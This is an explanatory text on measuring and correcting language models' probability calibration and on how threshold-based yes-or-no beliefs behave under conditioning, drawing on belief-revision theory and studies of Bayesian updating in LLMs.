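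| Model | BoolQ: ECE | BoolQ: one-bit error | MMLU: ECE | MMLU: one-bit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.218 | 0.025 | 0.131 | 0.001 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.114 | 0.018 | 0.060 | 0.012 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.265 | 0.011 | 0.145 | 0.001 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.346 | 0.057 | 0.194 | 0.021 |

The one-bit estimates are good enough to show that Qwen is the worst calibrated of the four models and Llama the best. With eight queries per claim, it is better to recover each ratio by bisection, which reduced the error to 0.002 or less for every model. Plaud and colleagues also computed the ECE from stated confidences, and the result differed from the token-based figure by 0.02 to 0.40. They treat this difference as an error, but a stated probability is a separate output with its own calibration, so the difference mainly shows that one can't be substituted for the other.

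### Correcting the temperature

Recalibration corrects a model's probabilities using claims whose truth is known. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides every log-odds by one number T, chosen to give the best logarithmic score on those claims. With T = 2, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.75.

Kadavath and colleagues had an early success with this method in 2022, when they tested models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. When the prompt listed lettered options, the largest models' probabilities for the letters were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. Calibration generally improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. The largest model was also well calibrated on true or false questions, except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy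 and calibration much worse, because even the largest model avoided that option. P(True) for the model's own answers was poorly calibrated unless the prompt included examples.

Those models had only learned to predict text. When Kadavath's team tested versions trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the replies people prefer, calibration looked very poor. The team expected this, because such training pushes probability toward whatever earns the most reward. Setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the calibration on three tests. For a question with two options, that temperature lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.86. Because the same temperature worked on all three tests, the training seems to have exaggerated the models' confidence without destroying the information in it. The team warned that heavier reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways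 that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

Plaud and colleagues show how to find the temperature from one threshold answer per claim. Rescaling never changes the order of probabilities, so if a model answers yes when asked whether a claim's probability is at least 0.9, the rescaled probability is at least 0.75 when T = 2. The evaluator can therefore ask each question once and use the same answers to estimate the logarithmic score at every candidate temperature.

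A direct version of this estimate is too low at high temperatures. As T grows, every rescaled probability approaches one half, so the true score approaches log 2, or 0.69. But the estimate from any finite set of answers approaches 0, which would be a perfect score, so a search for the best temperature may choose one that is far too high. Estimating only the difference between the score and that of a forecaster who always gives a probability of 0.5 fixes this. That forecaster would answer yes at every threshold up to one half and no above it, so only answers that differ from the forecaster's contribute to the estimate.

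With 1,024 labelled questions per trial, the corrected method achieved on average over 98% of the improvement that ordinary temperature scaling gave with full access. A method that recovered each ratio first needed five or six queries per claim to do as well. The user can then set the temperature in the model's interface to the fitted value. Under greedy decoding, temperature has no effect on the reply, so she can move the threshold instead. With T = 2, for example, the recalibrated probability is at least 0.75 exactly when the raw ratio is at least 0.9.

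### Isotonic regression and Venn–Abers predictors

Temperature scaling can't move a probability across one half, so it can't correct a model when only 40% of the claims it rates at 0.7 are true. Isotonic regression can correct this error because it assumes only that claims with higher scores should get probabilities at least as high as claims with lower scores. It sorts the labelled claims by score and gives each one its truth value, 1 for true and 0 for false. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, it replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until the values never decrease.

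Suppose four labelled claims have scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and truth values of 0, 1, 0 and 1. The middle two truth values fall as the score rises, so isotonic regression replaces both with their average, and the fitted probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. A new claim with a score of 0.95 would get a probability of 1, which is far too confident after four examples.

A Venn–Abers predictor deals with this by fitting the curve twice for each new claim, first adding the claim to the labelled set as false and then as true. In the example, adding it as false pulls the last four values together and gives it a probability of 0.5. Adding it as true gives 1. The gap between these two probabilities, p₀ = 0.5 and p₁ = 1, shows how little the four labels have established. To get a single number, one can use

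p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁),

which gives 2/3 here. If the labelled and new claims come from the same source in random order, the probability from the fit with the correct label is perfectly calibrated. The user doesn't know which fit that is, but with many labels the two are usually close.

Giovannotti and Gammerman (2024), in *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering*, applied the method to Llama 2 7B on BoolQ, this time with the passages. They used about 2,500 labelled questions to fit the predictor and 10,156 to test it, and reported consistently better calibration than with temperature scaling. The method uses only the order of the Yes–No ratios, so changing the model's temperature doesn't affect its results. Unlike temperature scaling, it needs a score for every claim, including each new one, so one threshold answer per question isn't enough. Both methods also need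 labelled claims that resemble the new ones. Otherwise the correction can be wrong, as it was when Moon's curve was fitted on one set of questions and was too lenient on another.

### How well calibrated recent models are

Two studies from April 2026 find severe overconfidence in much newer models, at least when the models state their probabilities. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to estimate 400 population statistics, such as rates of smoking or diabetes. For each statistic, the model gave a range that should contain the true figure with 95% probability. In effect, it was answering yes, at a 95% threshold, to the claim that the figure lay in the range. Only 9% to 44% of the ranges contained the true figure, depending on the model and its reasoning effort.

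Larger models did better (43% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 10% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5), but more reasoning had no consistent effect. Some of the shortfall may be due to wording, because at least some prompts asked for a "95% confidence interval", which a model could interpret as the sampling error of a large survey instead of its own uncertainty. Hobor and colleagues then widened each model's ranges by a factor estimated from 30% of the questions, and the widened ranges mostly contained the truth about as often as they should.

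The other study, *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026), asked twelve models for an answer and a stated confidence. The ECE was between 3% and 14% on the medical multiple-choice questions of MedQA, and between 49% and 84% on the open factual questions of SimpleQA. DeepSeek-R1, for example, had an ECE of 2.6% on MedQA and 52.7% on SimpleQA. Its good result on MedQA may not require much self-knowledge, because a model that gets 92% of questions right can keep its ECE at 2% by always stating 90%. On SimpleQA it got only 30% right, and its confidence didn't fall to match.

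The 2022 finding that large models are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions has partly held up, but it does not hold for questions where the model must supply an obscure fact. Neither of the 2026 studies tested yes or no answers or covered models released later that year, so their figures should not be applied directly to a newer model's Yes–No ratio.

### Judging confidence by decisions

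The BAS study takes its name from the Behavioral Alignment Score, which measures how useful a model's confidence would be for deciding when to answer. It uses the familiar scheme in which a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A program gives the model's answer whenever the stated confidence s is at least t, and the score is the average over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A right answer earns 1 at every threshold up to s, so it scores s. A wrong answer scores

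−∫₀^s t/(1 − t) dt = s + ln(1 − s).

If the answer is right with probability p, the expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s). This is highest when s equals p, so BAS is a proper score. In Schervish's terms, it gives threshold t a weight of 1/(1 − t), so a threshold of 0.99 has 50 times the weight of a threshold of 0.5. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally.

On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium got 19% and 20% of the questions right and had ECEs of 68.1% and 68.8%. They were also about equally good at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones. But Llama's BAS was lower (−2.97, against −1.26 for Mistral) because Llama gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 1. A wrong answer scores −1.40 at a confidence of 0.9 and −3.62 at 0.99, although the two differ by only 0.09 in their effect on calibration error. The difference between the models matters to someone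 who acts only on answers with very high confidence, but ECE doesn't show it.

However, the size of the difference depends on the cap placed on stated confidence. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of 1 would score minus infinity, so Wu and Gustafsson's team capped confidence at 0.9999, which gives that answer a score of −8.2. With a cap of 0.99, it would score −3.6. A stated confidence of "1.0" may only be a rounded figure, in which case BAS penalizes the model for certainty it doesn't have.

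A model can also have a low calibration error and still a low BAS. Isotonic regression, fitted on 1,000 other SimpleQA questions, cut the ECE of Llama 3.3 from 68.1% to 1.5% and that of Phi-4 from 84.1% to 1.8%. Their BAS rose to 0.024 and 0.004, barely above the score of 0 for always abstaining. Phi-4 got 8.5% of the questions right, and stating 8.5% confidence in every answer would also have scored about 0.004. Its corrected confidences accurately reflected how often it was wrong, but they gave a user almost no information about which answers to trust.

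### Calibration without coherence

A model can be calibrated on both a set of claims and their negations and still give incoherent probabilities for every claim and its negation. Suppose that it gives a probability of 0.7 to half of the claims, of which 70% are true, and 0.3 to the other half, of which 30% are true. It gives 0.5 to every negation, and half of the negations are true. Both sets of probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but the probabilities of each claim and its negation sum to 1.2 or 0.8 instead of 1.

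*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested for such conflicts in September 2026. It compared Qwen3.8-27B with Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text. The 160 test items were pairs of sentences and medical abstracts, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. For each item, the models were asked whether each label applied, whether it did not, whether one of the other two did, and which of the three was right. The laws of probability connect the answers, so the test doesn't require knowing the correct label. The table covers the 480 pairs of a statement and its negation.

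| Source of the probability | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Pairs off by more than 0.1 | Pairs with both on the same side of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated probability | 0.122 | 12% | 12% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, Yes–No ratio | 0.293 | 67% | 42% |

The last row shows that token probabilities can be seriously inconsistent. In 196 of the 480 pairs, a 50% threshold on Qwen's ratio would reject both a statement and its negation. The word "not" can't be the whole cause, because the ratio was also too low when the question named the other two labels instead of using "not". Jev did better, but its errors were about five times what random variation between repeated calls would produce, and its probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14 on average. Li and colleagues ran Qwen with its reasoning switched off, so a version that reasons before answering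 might be more consistent.

One threshold answer to each question would be enough to measure this kind of incoherence over a large set of pairs. The evaluator draws independent uniform thresholds, t for the claim and u for its negation, and records the answers a and b as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The quantity 2ta + 2ub + 2ab − 2a − 2b + 1 averages to the squared difference between the sum of the pair's credences and 1, but again a single pair's value reveals almost nothing about that pair.

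### The nearest coherent probabilities

Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, measure incoherence as the distance from a model's probabilities to the nearest coherent set, meaning one that obeys the laws of probability. For the distances they consider, including the sum of squared differences, exactly one coherent set is nearest if any lies at a finite distance. That set can replace the original probabilities.

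Suppose a model gives three mutually exclusive labels probabilities of 0.60, 0.34 and 0.20, which sum to 1.14. Subtracting a third of the excess from each gives the nearest coherent set by squared distance, about 0.553, 0.293 and 0.153. This improves the total Brier score of the three by 0.0065, whichever label is correct. The improvement follows from a general theorem by Joel Predd and colleagues, which Hess and Levine build on. If the distance comes from a proper score, the nearest coherent set scores better than the original on that score, whatever the outcome.

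The same method combines different answers about one claim. For the claim that the Danube is longer than the Dnieper, the Yes–No ratio is 0.70 and the stated probability is 0.85, which can't both be the probability of the claim. Squared distance gives their average, 0.775, while the distance that comes from the logarithmic score averages their log-odds and gives 0.784. The choice of distance matters more when one of the numbers is close to 0 or 1, because averaging log-odds gives extreme numbers more influence.

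Making probabilities coherent doesn't calibrate them, and it can spoil good calibration. In the example of claims and negations, a claim at 0.7 and its negation at 0.5 become 0.6 and 0.4. The pair's average total Brier score improves from 0.46 to 0.44, but the claims are now miscalibrated, because 70% of those rated at 0.6 are true. It is therefore better to make the probabilities coherent first and then recalibrate the claims against known outcomes, which would move 0.6 back to 0.7. Setting each negation to one minus its claim's recalibrated probability keeps the pair coherent.

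## How conditioning changes yes or no answers

Someone's yes or no answers at one threshold don't determine their answers after new evidence, even if they cover every possible claim. Two people can give the same answer to every question, condition on the same evidence, and then give different answers. Their new credences depend on their prior credences and likelihood ratios, which can differ even when their original answers match.

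Suppose Anna and Ben are looking for a key that must be in the coat, the car or the office. Both say yes to a claim when their credence in it is at least 0.7.

| | Coat | Car | Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, before the search | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Ben, before the search | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Anna, after finding the coat empty | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Ben, after finding the coat empty | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

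Before the search, Anna and Ben both have a credence of at least 0.75 in any claim that holds if the key is in the coat, and at most 0.25 in any other, so they give the same answer to every yes or no question about where the key is. When they find that the coat is empty, each of them divides their credences in the car and the office by 0.25. Anna now says yes to the car, and Ben says yes to the office.

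A higher threshold would have revealed the difference between Anna and Ben before the new evidence. At 0.9, Anna says yes to "The key is in the coat or the car" because her credence is 0.95, while Ben says no because his is 0.80. Answers at every threshold would determine their credences, which in turn determine their answers after any evidence that had a probability above zero.

### Losing a yes by learning something already accepted

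A person's answer can even change from yes to no when she learns something she already accepted. Suppose one of five people, all equally likely, wrote an anonymous letter. Four are women, three of them left-handed, and the fifth is a left-handed man. A detective who says yes when her credence is at least 0.8 says yes to both "A woman wrote it" and "A left-hander wrote it", since four of the five people fit each description. Her credence that both claims are true is 0.6. She then learns that a woman wrote the letter. Three of the four women are left-handed, so her credence that a left-hander wrote it falls to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and her answer to the second claim becomes no.

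The detective has made no mistake. When she answered yes earlier, she still had a credence of 0.2 in the man, and all of that was also credence in a left-hander.

There is a limit to how far the credence can fall. Suppose she accepts both p and q at threshold t. Her credence that q is false is at most 1 − t, so her credence that p is true and q is false is also at most 1 − t. Her credence in p is at least t, and dividing gives

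P(not q given p) ≤ (1 − t)/t, so P(q given p) ≥ (2t − 1)/t.

Shear and Fitelson (2018), in *Two Approaches to Belief Revision*, prove this bound, and the detective's case meets it exactly.

| Threshold t | Lowest credence in q after learning p | Highest credence in the denial of q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 0.618 | 0.382 | 0.618 |
| 0.7 | 0.571 | 0.429 |
| 0.8 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| 0.9 | 0.889 | 0.111 |
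| 0.99 | 0.9899 | 0.0101 |

The credence in q can fall at most (1 − t)²/t below the threshold t. This limit is 0.05 when t is 0.8 and about 0.0001 when t is 0.99, so at high thresholds only claims that were very close to the threshold can be lost this way.

At low thresholds, learning an accepted claim can turn a yes to q into a yes to its denial. This can happen only if (1 − t)/t is at least t, or t² + t ≤ 1, which means t is at most (√5 − 1)/2 (about 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio). Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the five suspects are one left-handed woman, two right-handed women and two left-handed men. The detective says yes when asked whether the writer is a woman and whether the writer is left-handed, with a credence of 0.6 in each. After learning that a woman wrote the letter, the detective has a credence of 2/3 that the writer is right-handed and says yes to that instead.

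The limit doesn't apply to evidence that the detective had merely not ruled out. Suppose 20 of 25 suspects are left-handed, and the five right-handers and one left-hander live in the village. At a threshold of 0.8, she accepts that a left-hander wrote the letter. She has no view on whether the writer lives in the village, because her credence that the writer lives elsewhere is only 0.76. If she learns that the writer lives in the village, her credence in a right-hander rises to 5/6 and her answer reverses.

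### The AGM rules for revising beliefs

Logicians have studied how to revise beliefs without using credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* dates the subject to the mid-1980s. Its standard theory, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who proposed it in 1985. Its guiding idea is that someone who learns E should come to believe it while changing her other beliefs as little as possible. Her beliefs must always be consistent and closed under deduction, meaning she believes whatever follows from them. Shear and Fitelson compared the six basic AGM rules to the threshold rule combined with conditioning.

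| AGM rule | What it requires after learning E | Does the threshold rule always obey it? |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Believe E | Yes |
| Inclusion | Believe only what follows from the old beliefs together with E | Yes |
| Extensionality | Respond in the same way to logically equivalent evidence | Yes |
| Closure | Believe everything that follows from the new beliefs | No |
| Consistency | Hold consistent beliefs, unless E contradicts itself | No |
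| Preservation | Keep every old belief, if E is consistent with them all | No |

The threshold rule obeys inclusion, even though evidence often makes a claim more probable without proving it. The claim "E is false or X is true" fails only if E is true and X is false, so its credence before the evidence is at least as high as the credence in X given E. Anyone who says yes to X after learning E must therefore have said yes to this either-or claim before, and X follows from that claim together with E.

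Closure and consistency fail for the same reason as in the lottery paradox. Preservation can fail even when the beliefs are closed and consistent both before and after the evidence. In Shear and Fitelson's example, an object is drawn at random from an urn with four black circles, three black squares, two red circles and one red square. At a threshold of 0.85, the agent says yes only to logical truths and to the claim that the object is not a red square, which has a credence of 0.9. When the agent learns that the object is red, its credence in that claim falls to 2/3, so it gives the claim up. An AGM believer would keep the claim and conclude that the object is a circle.

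The threshold rule gives the better answer here, because two of the three red objects are circles and an agent who requires 85% confidence shouldn't accept a claim that is 67% likely. Under AGM, she can abandon a belief only when the evidence contradicts her beliefs, while the threshold rule also lets her abandon one that the evidence merely counts against. Shear and Fitelson prove that when preservation fails for someone whose beliefs were closed and consistent, AGM would leave her with every belief the threshold rule does, plus some extra ones. They describe AGM as the more risk-seeking policy.

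The urn also extends the point made with the lost key. Suppose a second urn holds 36 black circles, 30 black squares, 30 red circles and 4 red squares. At a threshold of 0.85, the agent again says yes only to "not a red square". But after learning that the object is red, the agent still says yes to that claim, with a credence of 30/34, or 0.88. Under AGM, the old beliefs and E would determine the new beliefs for both urns, because E is consistent with the old beliefs. When E contradicts them, as in the empty coat example, AGM too needs extra information, namely a ranking of how firmly the person holds her beliefs.

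The limit of 0.618 also appears in this comparison. Suppose someone's beliefs are closed and consistent, and she stops accepting X when she learns E, which she had neither accepted nor ruled out. Her earlier credence in "X and E" must have been above 1 − t, because otherwise she would have accepted that X and E are not both true, and since she accepted X, she would have ruled out E. That credence must also have been below t², because her credence in E and her credence in X given E were both below t. Both conditions can hold only if 1 − t is less than t², so t must be above 0.618. If she already accepted E, then by closure she also accepted "X and E", so she still answers yes to X after learning E.

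The threshold rule therefore obeys all six AGM rules when beliefs are closed and consistent and t is above one half and at most 0.618. Shear and Fitelson suggest that 0.618 answers the complaint that any threshold between one half and 1 is arbitrary. This is a weak reason to choose 0.618, because thresholds above it prevent reversals, while those at or below it guarantee agreement with AGM.

### What other accounts of belief give up

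A policy for revising beliefs tracks conditioning if forming beliefs from credences and then revising them gives the same result as conditioning the credences and then forming beliefs. Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly asked in 2012 whether a policy could do this, and they proved under plausible assumptions that no AGM policy can, as Mierzewski (2025) reports in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*. Eva, Shear and Fitelson (2022), however, compare AGM revision and conditioning through a version of the threshold rule in *Four Approaches to Supposition*, and interpret their results as support for the common claim that conditioning is the probabilistic version of revision.

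Lin and Kelly's rule compares the probabilities of the possible answers to a question instead of using a fixed threshold. It rules out any answer much less probable than the most probable one, say less than a fifth as probable. The person believes that one of the remaining answers is right. The rule works well with conditioning because evidence that eliminates some answers doesn't change the ratios between the probabilities of the others.

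However, the rule can lead you to believe something very improbable. *Belief Revision from Probability* (Goodman and Salow, 2023) describes a deck that is 90% likely to be a normal pack of 52 cards and 10% likely to consist of 52 aces of spades. Suppose the question is whether the deck is normal and which card you will draw. Each normal-deck answer has a probability of 0.9/52, or about 0.017, so the trick deck is nearly six times as probable as any of them. Under the rule, you then believe that the deck is the trick one, with a credence of only 0.1. Asking only whether the deck is normal avoids this result, but then drawing an ace of spades changes the ratio between the two answers' probabilities without ruling out either answer, and the rule loses some of its advantages.

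Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory strengthens the requirement of high probability. A claim is stable if its credence stays above the threshold t given any evidence consistent with it. The most damaging evidence leaves open only the least probable way for the claim to be true and every way for it to be false. So a claim is stable exactly when each possibility in which it is true has a credence more than t/(1 − t) times the credence that the claim is false. Under one version of the theory, the stability rule, a person should believe whatever follows from the strongest stable claim.

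Under this rule, the detective would never have formed her belief in a left-hander, so she could not lose it. At a threshold of 0.8, each writer she still considers possible would need a credence more than four times the combined credence of those she excludes. With five equally likely suspects, she can't exclude anyone. The stability rule also has implausible results in other cases. Suppose someone will toss a fair coin until it lands heads. The rule doesn't allow the belief that heads will come within the first hundred tosses, because if the first 99 all landed tails, the credence in that claim would be only one half.

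Suppose we know the strongest claim someone would believe after each possible piece of evidence, but nothing about her credences. Mierzewski's theorem gives necessary and sufficient conditions for some set of credences to produce exactly that pattern of beliefs through conditioning and the stability rule. This solves a version of the problem facing anyone who sees only yes or no answers. But the conditions are complicated, and a simple ranking of possibilities by plausibility can't represent the pattern.

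The resulting logic also lacks most forms of reasoning by cases. Suppose a parcel is equally likely to come by road or by rail, and by either route it has a probability of 2/3 of being on time. At a threshold of 0.6, someone who learns the route will believe that the parcel will be on time, whichever route it is. Someone who doesn't know the route can't believe this under the stability rule, even if she knows that learning the route would give her the belief either way. If she learned only that the parcel will be late unless it comes by road, her credence that it will be on time would fall to one half, so the claim isn't stable. Under the ordinary threshold rule, the answer is yes whether she learns that the route is road, learns that it is rail, or doesn't know.

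The stability rule with a fixed threshold breaks some AGM rules. Leitgeb also developed a version that obeys them. Shear and Fitelson point out that this version allows the threshold to change when the evidence arrives. A yes may then require a different credence after the evidence than before it.

Goodman and Salow also make belief relative to a question. Their rule ranks the answers by probability and takes them from the top until their total reaches t, including any ties. The person believes that one of these answers is right. If t is 0.99, someone watching the coin believes before the first toss that it will land heads within seven tosses, which has a probability of 0.992. The probability for six tosses is only 0.984. If the first toss lands tails, she believes that heads will come within the next seven and gives up her belief that it will come by the seventh toss. Preservation fails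 here, and Goodman and Salow think it should. If someone who saw no tosses learns that heads came within seven, which she already believed, she gains the belief that it came within six.

On this account, a person's beliefs depend on the question being asked. If the question before 100 tosses of a fair coin is how many heads there will be, she believes there will be at most 90. If the question is what the exact sequence will be, she has no beliefs about the outcome, because all the answers are equally probable.

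Goodman and Salow's comparison of the theories comes to this:

| | AGM | Threshold rule | Leitgeb | Lin and Kelly | Goodman and Salow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning an accepted claim never removes a belief | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learning an accepted claim never adds a belief | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Evidence consistent with the beliefs never removes one | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
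| Beliefs are closed under deduction | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Every belief has a high credence | Not required | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The column for Leitgeb assumes that the same threshold applies before and after the evidence, and that the evidence changes the ratio between the credences in two answers only by eliminating one of them.

Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025), in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, keep the threshold rule and ask when it still gives closed beliefs. If every possibility has some credence, then some threshold between one half and 1 gives closed beliefs that go beyond logical truths if and only if the credences contain a step. A step is a possibility with a higher credence than all the less probable ones combined, where at least one possibility must be less probable. Credences of 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05 have two steps,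 since 0.6 exceeds the remaining 0.4 and 0.3 exceeds the last two credences' total of 0.1. The beliefs are closed at thresholds of 0.6 and 0.9. Anna's credences have a step at 0.75, so her beliefs about the key were closed. The credences for the five equally likely suspects have no step.

They also propose replacing conditioning with a smaller change. When someone learns E, her credence in E rises only to t, or stays where it is if it was already higher. The rest follows Jeffrey's rule, which Richard Jeffrey devised for uncertain evidence:

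new credence in X = t × P(X given E) + (1 − t) × P(X given not E).

The detective's credence that a woman wrote the letter was already 0.8, so learning that a woman wrote it changes nothing, and she still answers yes when asked whether the writer is left-handed. But she also keeps a credence of 0.2 that the man wrote it, which the evidence has ruled out. A smaller change makes sense if the evidence came from a doubtful witness, but her new credence should then depend on how reliable the witness is, not on her threshold for saying yes. The method also doesn't restore the AGM rules, since closure, consistency and preservation can all still fail.

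On all of these accounts, the old beliefs alone are not enough to predict the new ones. Under both Leitgeb's rule and Goodman and Salow's, with t = 0.7, Anna and Ben both believe that the key is in the coat, but they disagree once they learn that the coat is empty. The same happens under Lin and Kelly's rule if it excludes answers less than a third as probable as the most probable one.

### Expected credence stays the same

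Although conditioning can change answers in many ways, it can't change the expected credence. If E might turn out true or false, then

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E).

The average of the two possible new credences, weighted by how probable each is, equals the present credence. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. Someone who expects the evidence to raise her credence on average should already have raised it.

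The expected credence after new evidence should equal the current credence, but the same isn't true of yes or no answers. Suppose the answer is yes when the credence is at least 0.7, and a credence of 0.75 will move to 0.9 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average credence is still 0.75, but an answer that was certain to be yes becomes no half the time. The change can be larger. A credence of 0.6 could move to 0.7 with probability 6/7 and to 0 with probability 1/7, so an answer that was certain to be no would become yes about 86% of the time. The share of answers that change at one threshold is therefore a poor measure of whether someone has updated correctly.

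The equation does exclude some patterns. If her credence is at least t now, it can't be below t after every possible result, because the average would then be below t too. So she can't coherently say yes now and expect to say no whatever she learns. The same reasoning rules out saying no now and expecting to say yes whatever she learns.

### A test for updating

An experimenter can use these results to check whether a language model updates coherently, without recovering its exact credences. Let H be the claim that a patient has kidney disease and E the claim that a screening test is positive. Before revealing the test result, she asks the model four threshold questions about each of three probabilities: that the patient has the disease, that the test is positive if the patient has the disease, and that the test is positive if the patient doesn't. The answers in this example are invented.

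| Probability | Answers | Range |
|---|---|---|
| P(H) | no at 0.5, yes at 0.25, no at 0.375, no at 0.3125 | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| P(E given H) | yes at 0.5, yes at 0.75, no at 0.875, no at 0.8125 | 0.75 to 0.8125 |
| P(E given not H) | no at 0.5, no at 0.25, yes at 0.125, yes at 0.1875 | 0.1875 to 0.25 |

The lowest possible credence after a positive result combines the lowest prior with the weakest evidence. The prior odds are 1 to 3 and the likelihood ratio is 0.75/0.25 = 3, which gives even odds, or a credence of 0.50. The highest possible credence combines prior odds of 0.3125/0.6875 = 0.455 with a likelihood ratio of 0.8125/0.1875 = 4.33, which gives odds of 1.97, or a credence of about 0.66. A coherent model's credence after the positive result must therefore lie between about 0.50 and 0.66. If the model then says yes at a threshold of 0.8, no set of coherent credences fits all 13 answers.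 A no at 0.5 would also be incoherent, but either answer at 0.6 would be coherent.

The threshold for the last question should be close to the edge of the range. A model that started from even odds instead of the disease's prevalence would end up with a credence between 0.75 and 0.81. It would fail at a threshold of 0.7 by answering yes, but could pass at 0.8 by answering no. The earlier ranges also need to be narrow. With only three questions about each probability, they would be 0.25 to 0.375, 0.75 to 0.875 and 0.125 to 0.25. The credence after the result could then be as high as 0.81, so a yes at 0.8 would not show an error.

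Two tests that take less work use the theory of accepted claims. If a model answers yes to p and yes to q at 0.8, it must still answer yes to q at 0.75 after learning p, although it may answer no at 0.8. And if it answers yes to "The patient has the disease" at 0.7 after a positive result, it must have answered yes at 0.7 beforehand to "Either the test will be negative or the patient has the disease". The second requirement is easy to meet when a positive result is improbable, because the either-or claim is then probable whatever the model's credence in the disease.

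A model can fail the 13-question test because its credences were incoherent before the result arrived or because it didn't condition on the result. The experimenter can distinguish these causes by asking beforehand, "If the test is positive, is the probability of disease at least 80%?" If the model says yes both to this and to the later question, its update agrees with its earlier conditional credence, so its credences were already incoherent. If it says no beforehand and yes afterwards, it didn't condition on the result.

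Both diagnoses assume that the model applies the thresholds and answers without error. If one answer in ten is wrong, all 13 are right only about 25% of the time. Taking the majority of three answers to each question raises this to 69%. Not every error affects the verdict, but one failure is still weak evidence, so the experimenter should run the test on many patients. She should also check that each answer depends on the threshold. A model that ignored both the thresholds and the test result and said yes to every question would pass, because coherent credences close to 1 fit all of those answers.

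The evidence in the likelihood questions must also match what the model later learns. If the model reads a message saying that the test was positive, E is the arrival of that message. The probability of that message may differ from the probability of a positive test, because the laboratory can make mistakes or the sender may report only positive results. A model that allowed for this might coherently keep its credence below 0.50, and the experimenter would wrongly record a failure.

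## Whether models update as Bayes' rule requires

The 13-question test compares a model only with its own earlier answers, so a model can pass it and still be badly calibrated. Suppose that 10% of a group of patients have kidney disease, and that a test is positive for 80% of the ill patients and 20% of the healthy ones. A model uses the correct rates for the test but starts with a credence of 0.3 that each patient is ill. After a positive result, its odds should rise from 3:7 to 12:7, which is a credence of 0.63, but only 31% of the patients who test positive are ill.

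A model that starts at 0.3 and answers 0.63 is consistent with its own prior credence and likelihoods, but its answer differs from the correct posterior of 0.31, which follows from the true prior and likelihoods. If it answered 0.31 instead, it would be correct but inconsistent with its own prior and likelihoods. An experimenter can check consistency on any claim, including moral claims that have no agreed answer, but she can check correctness only where she knows the probabilities, such as in a game or with a simulated coin.

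One equation covers most of the errors that researchers have found:

new log-odds = w × old log-odds + g × log(likelihood ratio) + d.

Under Bayes' rule, w and g are 1 and d is 0. If w is below 1, the model gives too little weight to its prior credence, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. If g is below 1, its credence moves too little for the strength of the evidence, which they call conservatism. The term d covers any shift that the evidence doesn't justify, such as one toward what the user seems to believe. The table applies some invented errors to the model that starts with a credence of 0.3 and gets a positive test result with a likelihood ratio of 4.

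| Update | New credence | Answer at 50% | Answer at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.63 | yes | no |
| w = 0.4 | 0.74 | yes | yes |
| g = 0.48 | 0.45 | no | no |
| d = 0.62 | 0.76 | yes | yes |
| w = 0.4 and g = 0.48 | 0.58 | yes | no |

When w and g are both too low, the errors nearly cancel in this case, and the answers at both thresholds match those of a perfect Bayesian. A few yes or no answers can therefore fail to reveal errors that would be large for a different prior or test.

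### Consistency with the model's own likelihoods

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, compared models' updates with those implied by the models' own likelihoods. In one example, the text describes a conversation about literature and continues "My favourite author is". The prior for Jane Austen is the probability the model then gives to her name. The posterior is the probability it gives to her name when the text also includes a sentence in which the speaker prefers to read social observers. To get the likelihood, the team put the author's name first and measured the probability of the sentence about social observers. They used a separate run of the model for each of the three probabilities.

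For a pair of authors such as Austen and Shakespeare, the expected update is the log of the likelihood ratio, and the observed update is the change in the log-odds of one author against the other. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between these updates, here across 6,460 combinations of option pair, evidence and opening context in 10 categories. The table gives the coefficient for six of the models. The gradient, which corresponds to g, is the slope of observed against expected updates.

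| Model family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Gradient | Updates in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 64% |
| GPT-2 | 1.61 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 68% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 74% |
| Llama 3 | 8.03 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.77 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |

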